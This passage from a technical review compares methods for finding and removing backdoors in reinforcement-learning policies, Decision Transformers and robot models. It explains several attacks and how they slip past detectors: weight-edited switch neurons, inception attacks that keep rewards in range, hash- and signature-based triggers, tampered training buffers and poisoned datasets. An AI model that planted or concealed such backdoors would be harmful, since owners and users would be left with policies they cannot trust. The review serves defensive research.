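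SHINE then looks for the features that determined the policy's action at those steps. It learns a mask that hides as much of each observation as possible while keeping the action the same. Suppose a patch makes the paddle in Pong move up wherever the ball is. Hiding the ball won't change the action, but hiding the patch will, so the mask should leave only the patch visible. SHINE averages the visible pixels over the decisive steps to get the restored trigger, and discards the result if it covers too much of the frame (more than 5%, for example). If the trigger is an opponent's moves, SHINE averages a sequence of states instead.

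Yuan and colleagues used an F1 score to measure how much the restored triggers overlapped the true ones. They tested Neural Cleanse and two other methods from image classification. FeatureRE searches for triggers using a network's internal features, and STRIP checks whether an output stays the same when other images are blended into the input.

| Game | SHINE | FeatureRE | STRIP | Neural Cleanse |
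|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0.998 | 0.936 | 0.853 | 0.268 |
| Breakout | 0.997 | 0.962 | 0.909 | 0.296 |
| Space Invaders | 0.998 | 0.927 | 0.934 | 0.217 |
| StarCraft team battle | 0.936 | 0.896 | 0.811 | 0.045 |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | 0.930 | – | – | – |
| Sumo (humanoids) | 0.973 | – | – | – |
| Ant race | 0.981 | – | – | – |

If every pixel counts equally, a method that returned 58 pixels, including all nine in the true patch, would score about 0.27, which is close to what Neural Cleanse scored on Pong. But Neural Cleanse has to construct a trigger from scratch, whereas SHINE extracts it from frames that contain it, so some of SHINE's lead must come from having better evidence.

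SHINE doesn't need many failed episodes, and still scored 0.978 on Pong with 20 failed and 180 successful ones. But if an attacker saves the trigger for one important occasion, there are no failures to analyse beforehand. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge this and call their defence postmortem.

All three methods also rely on the trigger reducing the policy's reward. If a backdoor made a delivery robot take a detour past a particular building but still arrive on time, the robot might lose hardly any reward, and all three would probably miss the backdoor.

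### When the value estimate is no guide

The easiest way to defeat BIRD is to supply a different value network. A policy doesn't need a value network to act, so a seller can leave it out or attach one from clean training. Chen and colleagues discuss both cases. A clean value network was never trained on the false rewards, so nothing in its training would lead it to give triggered frames a high value. The defender could train a new one by running the policy in a clean environment, but the trigger doesn't appear there either.

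BIRD's search can fail even with the original value network. In SleeperNets, the value of a triggered state equals the probability of the target action, so it can't exceed 1. If ordinary states in the same task have a value of 99, adding the trigger lowers the estimate, and the search should move away from the trigger. This prediction follows from the formulas, but BIRD's experiments don't test it because they predate SleeperNets.

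*Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Rathbun, Oprea and Amato, 2025) describes another attack, which keeps every reward within the task's normal range and instead changes the record of what the agent did. SleeperNets and TrojDRL often produce rewards outside that range. On Q\*bert, where normal rewards lie between 0 and 1, they produced rewards from about −5 to +6. A simple range check would catch these, and many training programs clip them automatically, which can make the attack fail.

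Suppose a good action leads to a reward of 1 on every later step, while the attacker's target action ends the episode with no reward. With a discount factor of 0.99, the good action is worth 99, so a bonus of 1 for the target action is too small to make the agent prefer it. The inception attack instead takes an episode in which the agent chose the good action, adds the trigger to the recorded observation, and changes the recorded action to the target action. In the altered record, the target action leads to the later rewards worth 99, and the bonus raises its value to 100, so the agent learns to prefer it when the trigger appears.

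In practice, the attack estimates which actions were good and concentrates on the steps where they were taken. With rewards kept in range, it succeeded 100% of the time on five of seven tasks, 93% on a network-defence task and 62% on highway merging. Under the same limits, SleeperNets succeeded 55.6% of the time on Q\*bert and TrojDRL 22.5%.

In the example, the trigger raises the value estimate by only about 1%, from 99 to 100. Ordinary errors in a value network could easily hide such a small difference from BIRD. Rathbun and colleagues argue more broadly that, because their attack works with any trigger, an attacker can choose one that evades a given defence of this type. Against BIRD, that might be a large or scattered pattern, since BIRD's penalties steer its search away from both.

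### Backdoors written straight into the weights

An attacker can also plant a backdoor without poisoning the training. *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (Vyas, Caron and colleagues, 2025) presents InfrectroRL, which edits the weights of a finished policy. The attacker could download a popular model, change it and upload it under a similar name.

The attack picks one neuron in the first layer to act as a switch and sets its weights to zero for every pixel outside the trigger. Inside the trigger, it makes each pixel as bright as possible if the neuron's weight for that pixel is positive and as dark as possible if the weight is negative. It then adjusts the weights and bias so that the neuron turns on for this pattern and almost nothing else. One neuron in each later layer amplifies the signal until it forces the target action.

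For example, a trigger could have nine white pixels, each with a brightness of 1 and a weight of 10, and the switch a bias of −89.9. The trigger gives 90 − 89.9 = 0.1, so the switch turns on. Darkening one pixel by just three of its 255 grey levels subtracts about 0.12, which turns the switch off. Small changes to the frame then have no effect on the switch's output, so the gradient provides no information about how close a search is to the trigger.

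The attack used no false rewards, so an accompanying value network contains no trace of it either. Vyas and colleagues applied BIRD and SHINE to policies with this backdoor in three Atari games. In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, the policies averaged −19.9 after BIRD and −20.4 after SHINE. Policies with a TrojDRL backdoor averaged 20.0 after BIRD and 20.9 after SHINE.

These scores measure each defence as a whole, including retraining, so they don't show whether the search failed. For BIRD, a failed search is the obvious explanation. SHINE's result is harder to explain, because SHINE doesn't use the value network and the trigger pixels alone should be enough to produce the target action. If the recordings contain triggered failures, its mask should find those pixels.

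### Hard-coded triggers

An attacker can add a backdoor without changing the original network. In one *PolicyGuard* test (Guo and Huang, 2026), the backdoor is an ordinary "if" statement that hands control to a separate, failing policy when the trigger appears. A defender who can read the program should spot this quickly, but the threat is realistic when the defender can only send observations to the policy and see its actions.

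Guo and Huang used AUROC to measure how well several detectors distinguished triggered steps from clean ones. AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a random triggered step a higher suspicion score than a random clean step, so 0.5 is chance. SCALE-UP, like STRIP, comes from work on image classifiers.

| Detector | Type of trigger | Learned backdoor | Hard-coded backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
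| Neural Cleanse | Pixel patch | 0.714 | 0.500 |
| STRIP | Pixel patch | 0.900 | 0.482 |
| SCALE-UP | Pixel patch | 0.841 | 0.476 |
| SHINE | Pixel patch | 0.819 | 0.826 |
| PolicyGuard | Pixel patch | 0.856 | 0.868 |
| PolicyCleanse | Opponent's moves | 0.718 | 0.503 |
| SHINE | Opponent's moves | 0.796 | 0.810 |
| PolicyGuard | Opponent's moves | 0.859 | 0.878 |

For the hard-coded patch, they replaced Neural Cleanse with a version that doesn't need access to the network. They attribute the failures to the backdoor bypassing the policy's learned parameters, so an optimiser can't use them to find the trigger. That can't fully explain why PolicyCleanse failed, because it never uses those parameters. More likely, a learned backdoor also responds to moves that resemble the trigger, whereas an "if" statement can require a close match. The opponent then gets no reward for near misses and has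 to find the right moves by chance in a space of 8 or 17 continuous dimensions.

SHINE and PolicyGuard remained effective because they examine what the policy does after the trigger appears. PolicyGuard learns normal behaviour and flags unfamiliar steps. It also detected the inception attack, with scores of 0.843 on Pong and 0.864 on Breakout. But the table measures only how well the methods flag suspicious steps, not whether they recover the trigger. To train against the backdoor, a defender would still have to work out which part of the flagged observation mattered.

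### Triggers that no efficient search can find

A better search might overcome some of these problems. Cryptography gives a reason to think that some triggers would defeat any practical search.

A cryptographic hash function turns an input into a fixed-length string. The string is easy to compute, but finding an input that produces a given string is believed to take an impractical number of guesses. Suppose a policy hashes 16 pixels of every frame and switches to the attacker's chosen behavior if the result matches a stored string. With 256 shades per pixel, there are 2¹²⁸ possible patterns, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. Trying them all at a billion per second would take about 10²² years. Changing one pixel by one shade gives an unrelated hash, so the defender can't tell whether a guess is close. The defender could read the stored string and every weight in the network and still not know the trigger.

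In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) build a backdoor for classifiers from digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The backdoored classifier changes its answer when its input contains a valid signature. They prove that, if nobody can forge the signatures, someone who can only query the classifier can't efficiently find any input on which it differs from the original.

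Each signature is also specific to one input, so a defender who captures a triggered input can't use it to make another. This would be a serious problem for SHINE, which assumes that the same pattern appears in every triggered frame.

The signature proof doesn't cover a defender who can inspect the network and might notice the part that checks signatures. Goldwasser and colleagues have a separate result for that case, in which even someone with all the weights and training data can't tell that there is a backdoor. But it applies to simple models with randomly chosen features, where the attacker tampers with the random choices, so it doesn't cover deep control policies. It also relies on more specialised assumptions about which mathematical problems are hard.

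Draguns, Gritsevskiy and colleagues (2024), in *Unelicitable Backdoors in Language Models via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits*, aim for something between the two. They build cryptographic operations into a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. A defender with full access to the weights might notice the unusual circuit but couldn't work out which input activates it, provided the cryptography is sound.

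The signature argument also applies to policies, because a policy is a function from inputs to outputs and the attacker can wrap the check around it. Delivering the trigger in the physical world is harder. An attacker who controls a digital video feed can set 16 pixels exactly, but a camera adds noise, and one wrong shade would change the hash. A pattern of 128 black or white squares, like a QR code, would be more reliable but much easier to see. Ordinary poisoned training is very unlikely to produce a hash function, so the attacker would also need to edit the weights or the program. No published work seems to have demonstrated a cryptographic backdoor in a control policy.

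These results limit the search for triggers but don't rule out other defences. Slightly changing the shade of every pixel before the policy receives the frame would break the 16-pixel trigger, even if the defender didn't know it existed.

### Why training misses what the search misses

If the search never turns on InfrectroRL's switch, retraining can't correct it, just as RADIAL's faint disturbances did nothing to change the unit that added up nine corner pixels. While the switch is off, its output is zero, and so are the gradients for its incoming and outgoing weights. Some training programs shrink all weights slightly at every step, which might eventually disable the switch, but that would happen without the adversarial examples too.

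With a learned backdoor, even a rough reconstruction of the trigger may activate some of the same neurons as the true trigger and give training something to correct. How close the reconstruction must be depends on the policy and the retraining method. If the search finds nothing, the defender has no particular trigger to train against, but the empty result doesn't prove that the policy is clean.

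## Retraining the policy against the trigger that was found

A defender who has found a trigger can add it to the policy's observations and train the policy to act well anyway. Many owners would probably first try clean fine-tuning, which is simpler and doesn't require knowing the trigger. They would train the policy a little longer on ordinary episodes and hope that it forgets the backdoor.

### Fine-tuning without the trigger

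Reinforcement learning corrects a policy in the states it visits. In a clean environment the trigger never appears, so the policy never gets a low reward for responding to it. Its behaviour in triggered states can still change, but only because the network uses some of the same weights for triggered and ordinary states.

Suppose a policy gives each action a score and takes the one with the highest. On ordinary frames, the correct action leads the attacker's action by 2 points. When a patch appears, a separate group of neurons adds 5 points to the attacker's action, which then leads by 3. Fine-tuning on ordinary episodes might increase the correct action's lead there to 3 points, but the attacker's action would still lead by 2 on triggered frames. The neurons that add the 5 points are inactive on ordinary frames, so this training doesn't correct them. And if the policy already plays well,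 it has little left to learn from ordinary episodes.

Chen and colleagues, who developed BIRD, fine-tuned backdoored policies in nine clean tasks and then tested them with the attacker's trigger present in every state. On Q\*bert, the triggered score rose from 150 to 173, while the same policies scored 13,488 without the trigger. To compare tasks with such different scores, we can calculate the share of the lost performance that a defence recovers:

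recovery = (triggered score after − triggered score before) / (clean score before − triggered score before)

Recovery is 0 if the defence makes no difference and 1 if the triggered score reaches the original clean score. For Q\*bert it is 23/13,338, or about 0.002. It was 0.08 or lower in all nine tasks.

Wang and colleagues had more success against their own backdoors in two-player games. They recorded 1,000 normal episodes and trained the victim on them for 200 epochs. The table shows the victim's win rates and, for comparison, the recovery Chen and colleagues got in three of the same games.

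| Game | Triggered, before | Triggered, after | No trigger, before | Recovery | Recovery in Chen and colleagues' test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant race | 23.8% | 39.0% | 49.9% | 0.58 | −0.04 |
| Humanoid race | 9.9% | 5.0% | 47.1% | −0.13 | – |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | 17.0% | 23.8% | 49.9% | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| Sumo | 10.9% | 22.5% | 28.1% | 0.67 | 0.07 |

The gains are modest in percentage points, but in the ant race and sumo they recover more than half of the win rate lost to the trigger. They also seem to be the most that fine-tuning can achieve, because another 500 epochs changed the win rates by only about one point. Wang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning strengthens the winning behaviour but can't make the policy forget the losing behaviour, because the trigger is rare in normal play. They attribute the drop in the humanoid race to overfitting.

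Their trigger is an opponent standing still, and normal games may well contain moments that resemble this. This could explain why fine-tuning did more here than against a pixel patch. But it doesn't explain why Chen and colleagues recovered almost nothing in the same games. They fine-tuned in the game itself instead of on a fixed set of recordings, which may have mattered.

Training for longer helps only slowly. In *UNIDOOR* (2025), the backdoor survived a million steps of fine-tuning on Acrobot, where the policy swings up a two-part arm, and five million on Pendulum, though the attack success rate gradually fell. A variant of fine-tuning that kept changing the learning rate reduced attack success by less and badly damaged performance on the ordinary task. In *BAFFLE* (2022), which tested policies trained on recorded data, fine-tuning on clean data for 50,000 epochs, a tenth of the original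 training, only slightly raised returns when the trigger was present.

### Curing the restored trigger but not the true one

The next option is to add the restored trigger to the observations and retrain the policy with the task's real rewards. In the lava example from the start of this report, turning left on a patched frame would again earn 0.9 and going forward would earn nothing, so the policy should learn to turn left.

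The policy can only learn from actions that it tries. If p is the probability of turning left, the average push towards that action from a basic policy-gradient method is proportional to 0.9·p·(1 − p). At p = 0.5 this is 0.225. If a strong backdoor has reduced p to 0.01, it is about 0.009, or 25 times weaker. A strong backdoor will therefore be slow to unlearn at first, even with the right trigger and rewards.

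The restored trigger may also be the wrong one. When Chen and colleagues retrained policies in this way, the policies performed better when the restored trigger was present, but the attacker's trigger still worked. Adding random noise to the restored trigger during training didn't fix this. The policies unlearned the attacker's trigger only when the restored one was very similar to it.

Suppose three neurons, A, B and C, each add 3 points to the score of the attacker's action when active, and the policy takes that action if its score is above 4. The true trigger activates A and B, while the restored trigger activates B and C, so each gives 6 points. Training against the restored trigger reduces B and C equally until each adds 2 points. The restored trigger now gives 4 points, which isn't enough to cause the attacker's action. But the true trigger gives 3 + 2 = 5 points, so the backdoor still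 works.

Retraining works even less well on some image classifiers. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) searched backdoored classifiers for alternative triggers, then fine-tuned the classifiers on those triggers with the correct labels. With three kinds of backdoor on CIFAR-10, the attack success rate stayed above 95% even for the alternative triggers used in the fine-tuning. The paper's explanation is that many patterns can exploit the same backdoor, so training against one leaves the rest available. Control policies may behave differently, since Chen and colleagues at least managed to stop the restored trigger from working.

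### BIRD's neuron reset

BIRD erases part of the network before retraining it. The defender runs the policy with the restored trigger, records how active each neuron is, and sets the weights of the 10 to 30 most active neurons to zero. The defender then retrains the whole network in an environment where the restored trigger occasionally appears, while limiting how far the network's actions on clean frames can change.

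In the three-neuron example, this sets B and C to zero. The true trigger then gives only A's 3 points, so the policy behaves properly, even though the defender never found it.

This works only if the two triggers activate some of the same neurons. Chen and colleagues compared the most active neurons under each trigger and found a large overlap, but some of it could come from neurons that are highly active on every frame, even without a trigger. Stronger evidence comes from their experiment retraining the same policies with and without the reset and testing them on the true trigger. One task was a StarCraft battle played by a team trained with the COMA algorithm.

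| | StarCraft (COMA), win rate | Recovery | You-Shall-Not-Pass, win rate | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triggered, no defence | 1.3% | – | 16.5% | – |
| Clean fine-tuning | 5.3% | 0.04 | 18.4% | 0.05 |
| Restored trigger, no reset | 6.7% | 0.06 | 29.5% | 0.36 |
| Restored trigger, with reset | 90.7% | 0.97 | 46.7% | 0.83 |
| No trigger, no defence | 93.0% | – | 52.8% | – |

In the StarCraft task, training against the restored trigger without the reset was barely better than training without any trigger, even though the restored triggers were strong. BIRD's detector correctly flagged all five backdoored policies, and it flags a policy only when the restored trigger reduces the return by at least 90% of the largest possible difference. So training against a pattern can barely help even when the pattern does about as much damage as the attacker's trigger.

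The paper gives a third result without the reset, 0.0% on Q\*bert, but that game is measured by score, not win rate. A score of zero would be worse than the 150 the policies got before any retraining. The figure could be a misprint or a sign that retraining ruined the policies, so it's safer to rely on the other two tasks.

With the reset, recovery on the true trigger ranged from 0.76 to 0.98 across the nine tasks. The three lowest results, from 0.76 to 0.83, were all in two-player games. Chen and colleagues appear to have retrained all five backdoored policies for each task, including any that the detector missed. A defender would not retrain the missed policies, so BIRD as a whole would do somewhat worse than these figures suggest.

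The reset may also leave parts of the backdoor behind. In the three-neuron example, A still adds 3 points to the attacker's action. Poisoned training would need to add only a little over 1 point to restore the backdoor, compared with over 4 in a policy that had never learned it.

### SHINE: retraining where the real trigger appears

SHINE avoids much of the problem of inaccurate triggers by retraining the policy in the environment where the attack is taking place. The real trigger keeps appearing there, so the policy gets low rewards for obeying it and not just an imitation of it. SHINE uses the restored trigger to sort the frames. The policy must stay close to its old actions on frames that seem clean, but has more freedom to change on the others.

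Yuan and colleagues compared this with direct retraining, which runs PPO in the same environment without sorting the frames. They also tested never-poisoned policies in that environment to show how well a cleaned policy should perform. The results in the table, all measured with the trigger present, are average scores for the first three games and win rates for the rest. QMIX is another algorithm for training teams.

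| Task | No defence | Direct retraining | SHINE | Never-poisoned policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −0.010 | 0.032 | 0.728 | 0.816 |
| Breakout | 16.4 | 20.4 | 28.6 | 19.5 |
| Space Invaders | 108 | 639 | 833 | 836 |
| StarCraft (QMIX) | 19.6% | 82.6% | 99.1% | 99.0% |
| StarCraft (COMA) | 62.0% | 88.9% | 92.3% | 96.3% |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | 17.9% | 27.8% | 48.2% | 50.2% |
| Sumo | 10.4% | 23.6% | 32.4% | 34.5% |
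| Ant race | 16.2% | 37.6% | 52.4% | 53.5% |

SHINE's policies score close to the never-poisoned ones in almost every test. In Breakout they do much better, probably because the extra training improved their play overall. Better play can hide a remaining reaction to the trigger, which is a weakness of judging a defence by its score. But Yuan and colleagues also looked at actions in Pong, and found that the retrained policy chose them in almost the same proportions with and without the trigger.

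Direct retraining does better than the Pong result suggests. In six of the eight tasks, it recovers 60% to 92% of the lost performance, far more than clean fine-tuning did in Chen and colleagues' tests. The obvious difference is that direct retraining exposes the policy to the trigger.

Direct retraining may have failed in Pong because of the type of attack. The backdoor in the table always forces the same action. When Yuan and colleagues used a backdoor that makes the policy act randomly, direct retraining reached 0.412 in Pong and SHINE only 0.530. A policy that acts randomly on triggered frames will often try good actions and can learn that they work, whereas one that nearly always takes the same bad action learns much more slowly, as in the lava calculation. This can't be the whole explanation, because SHINE also learns from rewards and still reached 0.728 against the fixed-action backdoor.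 Direct retraining also made the policy worse at ordinary Pong, which must have lowered its score when the trigger was present.

SHINE depends heavily on sorting the frames correctly. Yuan and colleagues ran the same retraining with triggers from Neural Cleanse and FeatureRE. In the QMIX task, the win rates were 23.8% and 33.2% respectively, compared with 82.6% for direct retraining, which uses no restored trigger. Neural Cleanse's triggers did worse than direct retraining in all five tasks where the researchers could apply them, and FeatureRE's did worse in four. When the restored trigger is wrong, frames with the real trigger probably end up among the "clean" ones, where retraining makes the policy keep its old, harmful actions.

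FeatureRE's trigger for Pong overlapped the true one with an F1 score of 0.936, compared with 0.998 for SHINE's, yet retraining with FeatureRE's trigger reached only 0.124. If such a small difference in overlap matters this much, a high score for trigger restoration is weak evidence that the retraining will work.

Yuan and colleagues tested SHINE with the trigger at random steps, whereas Chen and colleagues tested BIRD with it at every step, so SHINE's test was easier in that respect. But SHINE also worked in Pong when the trigger was on every frame, scoring 0.805. Even with a trigger restored from only 20 failed games, the retrained policy scored 0.698.

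### PolicyCleanse: correcting the lost games

PolicyCleanse avoids the problem of rarely tried actions by showing the policy what it should have done. Its search produces recordings of games in which the opponent's moves made the suspect policy fail. At each step of these games, the defender looks for the action that would have earned the suspect the most reward from then on and substitutes it for the original. If a trustworthy policy for the same game is available, it can supply the actions instead. The suspect then learns to imitate a mixture of the corrected games and normal ones.

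Guo and colleagues compared PolicyCleanse with Wang and colleagues' clean fine-tuning, using the same amount of data for both. Against an opponent performing the attacker's trigger, PolicyCleanse had the higher win rate in all four games, but its smallest lead was only about 3 percentage points. Fine-tuning alone helped considerably in the ant race and You-Shall-Not-Pass, which supports Wang and colleagues' more favourable results over those of Chen and colleagues.

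The restored moves differed visibly from the attacker's in some games, so training on an approximate trigger carried over to the true one to some extent. One reason may be that PolicyCleanse trains on many restored triggers, which probably cover more of the moves that set off the backdoor than one pattern with random noise would. In the humanoid games, mixing about 1,500 restored triggers with 100,000 normal games gave the best results. The ant race needed fewer triggers, and using more than 1,000 made the policy worse.

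### A comparison of the defences

Yu and colleagues compared several of these defences with BehaviorGuard, their own method, which replaces suspicious actions while the policy runs. They write that direct retraining fails in all the competitive games and that SHINE struggles with triggers that unfold over several steps, but their results for those games are less clear-cut. The table shows win rates with the trigger, except in the last column.

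| Game | No defence | Direct retraining | BIRD | SHINE | BehaviorGuard | No trigger, no defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | 18.3% | 27.7% | 43.6% | 47.2% | 47.8% | 48.7% |
| Sumo | 15.9% | 27.8% | 29.3% | 35.8% | 36.6% | 33.0% |
| Ant race | 18.8% | 37.4% | 42.4% | 45.2% | 49.7% | 49.9% |

Direct retraining is partly successful, recovering 31%, 70% and 60% of the lost performance in the three games. SHINE recovers more, with 85% in the ant race and at least 95% in the other two.

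These figures probably aren't independent evidence for the older defences. Yu and colleagues' scores for BIRD often differ greatly from those in the original BIRD paper. In Breakout, for example, the triggered score after BIRD is 404 in one paper and 269 in the other. But when the scores are converted to recovery, they agree to within 0.2 percentage points in all eight tasks the papers share. Separately trained policies would be very unlikely to match so closely, so Yu and colleagues may have rescaled the published results to fit their own baseline. Outside evidence comes from Vyas and colleagues, whose backdoor written into the weights evaded both BIRD and SHINE.

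Yu and colleagues' results for newer attacks tell us more. They averaged the recovery over several tasks for each type of attack.

| Attack | BIRD | SHINE | BehaviorGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard attacks | 0.88 | 1.07 | 1.05 |
| Rewards kept within a normal range | 0.64 | 0.72 | 1.09 |
| Patch that appears in each corner in turn | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| Sequence of actions by members of a team | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.95 |

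The inception attack is the one that keeps rewards in range. Rathbun and colleagues, who created it, say it easily evades BIRD. In Yu and colleagues' tests, the attack weakens BIRD, but BIRD still recovers nearly two thirds of the lost performance. BehaviorGuard does best against all three newer attacks, but it leaves the backdoor in the policy.

### Attackers who know about the defence

To test BIRD's neuron reset against an attacker who anticipates it, Chen and colleagues penalised large weights while planting a backdoor in Space Invaders policies, so that no neuron would become unusually active. BIRD still raised the triggered score from 170 to 512, compared with 582 without the trigger. It therefore recovered 0.83 of the score lost to the trigger, slightly less than the 0.89 it recovered against the ordinary attack. The penalty also weakened the backdoor, which lowered the score only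 to 170, whereas the ordinary attack had lowered it to 19.

A patch that changes position might defeat both BIRD and SHINE, but neither team managed to plant one that worked well. In Space Invaders, the moving patch reduced the score only from 580 to 510, or to 445 when the attacker chose a specific action. In Pong, the reductions were 1.2% and 30.3%. Both teams describe how their methods could handle a moving patch, but they couldn't properly test this without a strong attack.

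SHINE creates clean frames by covering a suspected trigger with black pixels, and Yuan and colleagues also tried to exploit this. If the trigger is already black, covering it changes nothing, so they covered it with a blurred average of the recorded frames instead. The retrained Pong policies then scored 0.725 against a black trigger and 0.727 against one made of average pixels, about the same as against the ordinary trigger.

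All these attacks leave the policy with a single backdoor, as both defences assume. An attacker could plant two and use only one. SHINE's recordings would not contain the unused trigger, and BIRD might find only the trigger that raises the value estimate most. Retraining could still weaken the unused backdoor if it shared neurons with the other, but neither team tested this.

Retraining can reintroduce a backdoor if the training software is compromised. Vyas and colleagues describe an attack called TrojanentRL, which is built into the rollout buffer, the part of the training software that stores recent steps for the policy to learn from. The tampered buffer alters observations and rewards during training, so any policy trained with it, even from scratch, learns the backdoor. They argue that this defeats any defence based on retraining if the defender uses the same software. A defender should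 therefore retrain with a copy of the software from a source that the policy's supplier doesn't control.

### Owners who can't retrain

Some owners can't retrain because they can only send observations to the policy and receive its actions. Chen, Chin and colleagues (2026) add in *Plan2Cleanse* that retraining takes a lot of computation, especially for large models. The small policies in these experiments can be retrained fairly quickly. Yu and colleagues measured 1.1 hours of retraining for BIRD and just under 2 for SHINE, not counting the search for the trigger.

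Plan2Cleanse searches for sequences of an opponent's moves that make the policy fail, then checks for them during play. When it detects one, it uses a simulator to plan a few steps ahead and replaces the policy's action with a safer one. This raised the win rate in humanoid games from 35% to 53% but, like BehaviorGuard, it leaves the backdoor in the policy.

### Which standards the retrained policies meet

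BIRD, SHINE and PolicyCleanse all improve performance with the attacker's own trigger, not only with the restored one. SHINE comes closest to the true-trigger standard, with policies that nearly match never-poisoned policies in the same environment. BIRD comes close in several tasks but fails to recover about a fifth to a quarter of the lost performance in sumo and the ant race. PolicyCleanse outperforms fine-tuning, but this doesn't establish that its policies react to the trigger as a never-poisoned policy would.

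The similar-trigger standard remains untested. Chen and colleagues varied the size and shape of the trigger, and Yuan and colleagues tried three shapes in four sizes, with final Pong scores between 0.548 and 0.818. But for each variation, both groups planted a new backdoor and tested the cleaned policy with that backdoor's own trigger. Their experiments show that the defences work on a range of triggers, but not whether a cleaned policy ignores variations of its own trigger.

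None of the three teams reports training its cleaned policies on more poisoned data to see how quickly the backdoor returned. The results are therefore evidence of suppression, but not yet of removal. SHINE seems the most likely to pass such a test because its policies train on the real trigger, and image classifiers fine-tuned on the real trigger passed in Min and colleagues' work. BIRD trains against an approximation of the trigger, so it seems more likely to leave something like neuron A behind.

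## Decision Transformers and robot models

BIRD, SHINE and PolicyCleanse all use rewards to evaluate a policy, and BIRD also needs a value network. Many newer policies learn by imitating recorded behavior. They have no value network, and some are trained without rewards.

### How these models choose actions

A Decision Transformer treats control as a matter of predicting the next item in a sequence. As Dai, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *TrojanTO*, set it out, the network reads the last K states, the last K actions and a running number called the return-to-go, which is the total reward still to come. During training, the recordings supply this number. In use, the owner picks a target return at the start, and the program subtracts each reward as it arrives. The network then outputs an action, and training minimises

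average over t of ‖π(last K returns-to-go, states and actions) − a(t)‖²

where a(t) is the action in the recording. In LavaWorld, an owner could ask for a return of 0.93. The only reward comes on the final step, so the number stays at 0.93 throughout, and the policy should act as the agent did in recordings that reached the goal quickly.

A vision-language-action model takes a camera image, a written instruction and often the positions of the robot's joints. It usually outputs a chunk of several movements at once, 50 in *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (2026). Some models write each movement as a series of tokens, like words, while others produce the whole chunk as continuous numbers. These models are also trained by imitation, and *TrapVLA* (2026) gives the usual objective as the average absolute difference between the model's chunk and the demonstrator's.

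BIRD's search needs a value network to guide it, and a Decision Transformer has none. The defender also has more inputs to search. HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, has 17 state readings and 6 action values. An ordinary policy sees only the 17 readings, but a Decision Transformer with a 20-step window sees the readings, actions and return-to-go for each step, which makes 20 × (17 + 6 + 1) = 480 numbers. The trigger could be in any of them. Dai and colleagues built backdoors in which a single triggered step made the policy repeat the attacker's action for up to 15 more steps. A defender who checked only the current state during those steps would see nothing wrong with it. The effect ends once the trigger leaves the window, whereas Wang and colleagues' LSTM backdoor could keep a policy losing for the rest of the game.

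In robot models, the trigger can be an object, a phrase or a joint reading. *TMT* (2026) shows a robot that puts a carrot in a pot when asked, but picks up a knife instead if an eggplant is on the table. TrapVLA's trigger is a phrase at the start of the instruction. The trigger in *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* is a false report of the robot's joint positions, so the camera image contains no trigger.

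Imitation does make it easier for the defender to teach the policy a correct action it rarely takes. In the earlier lava example, a policy that turned left with probability 0.01 got a push of only about 0.009 towards turning left. If the defender can supply the correct action, the standard imitation loss for discrete actions gives a push of 1 − 0.01 = 0.99, over 100 times stronger. The defender can often do this, because a trigger that only changes what the policy observes doesn't change the task. The defender can therefore add the trigger to a clean recording and keep the original action.

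### Poisoned recordings

*BAFFLE* plants a backdoor by altering a dataset that other people will download. The attacker first trains a policy on the data to minimize return, then runs this policy on a sample of the recorded states to get bad actions. The attacker adds the trigger to those states, replaces the recorded actions with the bad ones, and gives each altered step a reward higher than 75% of those in the dataset. The attacker needs no access to the environment or to the victim's training.

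Poisoning 10% of the data reduced trigger-free performance by 3.4% on average over four tasks and nine training algorithms. When the trigger appeared for 20 steps in a row, returns fell by 47% to 65%, depending on the task. The trigger had little effect on policies that had never been poisoned. When it appeared once every 20 steps, they lost 3.3% of their performance, while poisoned policies lost 27.4%.

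None of the nine algorithms was a Decision Transformer, but one was plain behavioural cloning, which copies the recorded actions and ignores rewards. It lost 59.9% on average with the 20-step trigger, about as much as most of the others. So the attack can't require the false rewards, at least against policies trained by imitation.

The defences worked poorly. Clean fine-tuning changed triggered performance by 3.4%, 8.1%, −0.9% and 1.2% in the four tasks. Neural Cleanse identified at most one of the nine poisoned policies in each task. The paper suggests unlearning the poisoned data, citing Zeng and colleagues' adversarial method among others, but doesn't test this approach.

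### Altering a finished Decision Transformer

TrojanTO starts from a trained model and a few recorded trajectories, with a poisoning budget of 0.3% of trajectories. The attacker keeps only the longer ones, which are more likely to show competent behaviour, and makes two copies of each training batch, leaving one clean. In the other, the attacker adds the trigger to the state at one randomly chosen step and trains the network to output the target action there. The attack alternates between adjusting the network and adjusting the trigger's values for the first half of training, then adjusts only the network. Changing the rewards made almost no difference.

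Across six tasks and three types of model, the attack succeeded 71.9% of the time, and the policies kept 91.4% of a clean policy's return. BAFFLE's method succeeded 36.9% of the time with 10% of the data. This comparison is a little unfair because Dai and colleagues counted a success only when the policy produced a particular action, whereas BAFFLE aims for low returns.

They then tried five defences on Decision Transformers whose backdoors worked every time. Two only try to detect the backdoor. One of these, activation clustering, found nothing, apparently because the network's internal activity differs far more between states, actions and returns than between triggered and clean states. The table shows the other three defences, with pruning in two versions. The first three rows are averages over three tasks, and the last row covers HalfCheetah alone.

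| Defence | Attack success afterwards | Clean return, relative to a clean policy |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the 20% of neurons that react most to the trigger | 33% | 38% |
| Remove the 20% of neurons with the smallest weights | 100% | 29% |
| Strip unusual components from each state | 0% | 1% |
| Fine-tune on 10 clean recordings | Near 0% | Largely kept |

The defense in the first row is worse than its results suggest, because the defender needs the trigger to find out which neurons react to it. But the row isn't a fair test of BIRD's neuron reset, because BIRD retrains the policy afterwards, which might have restored much of the lost performance.

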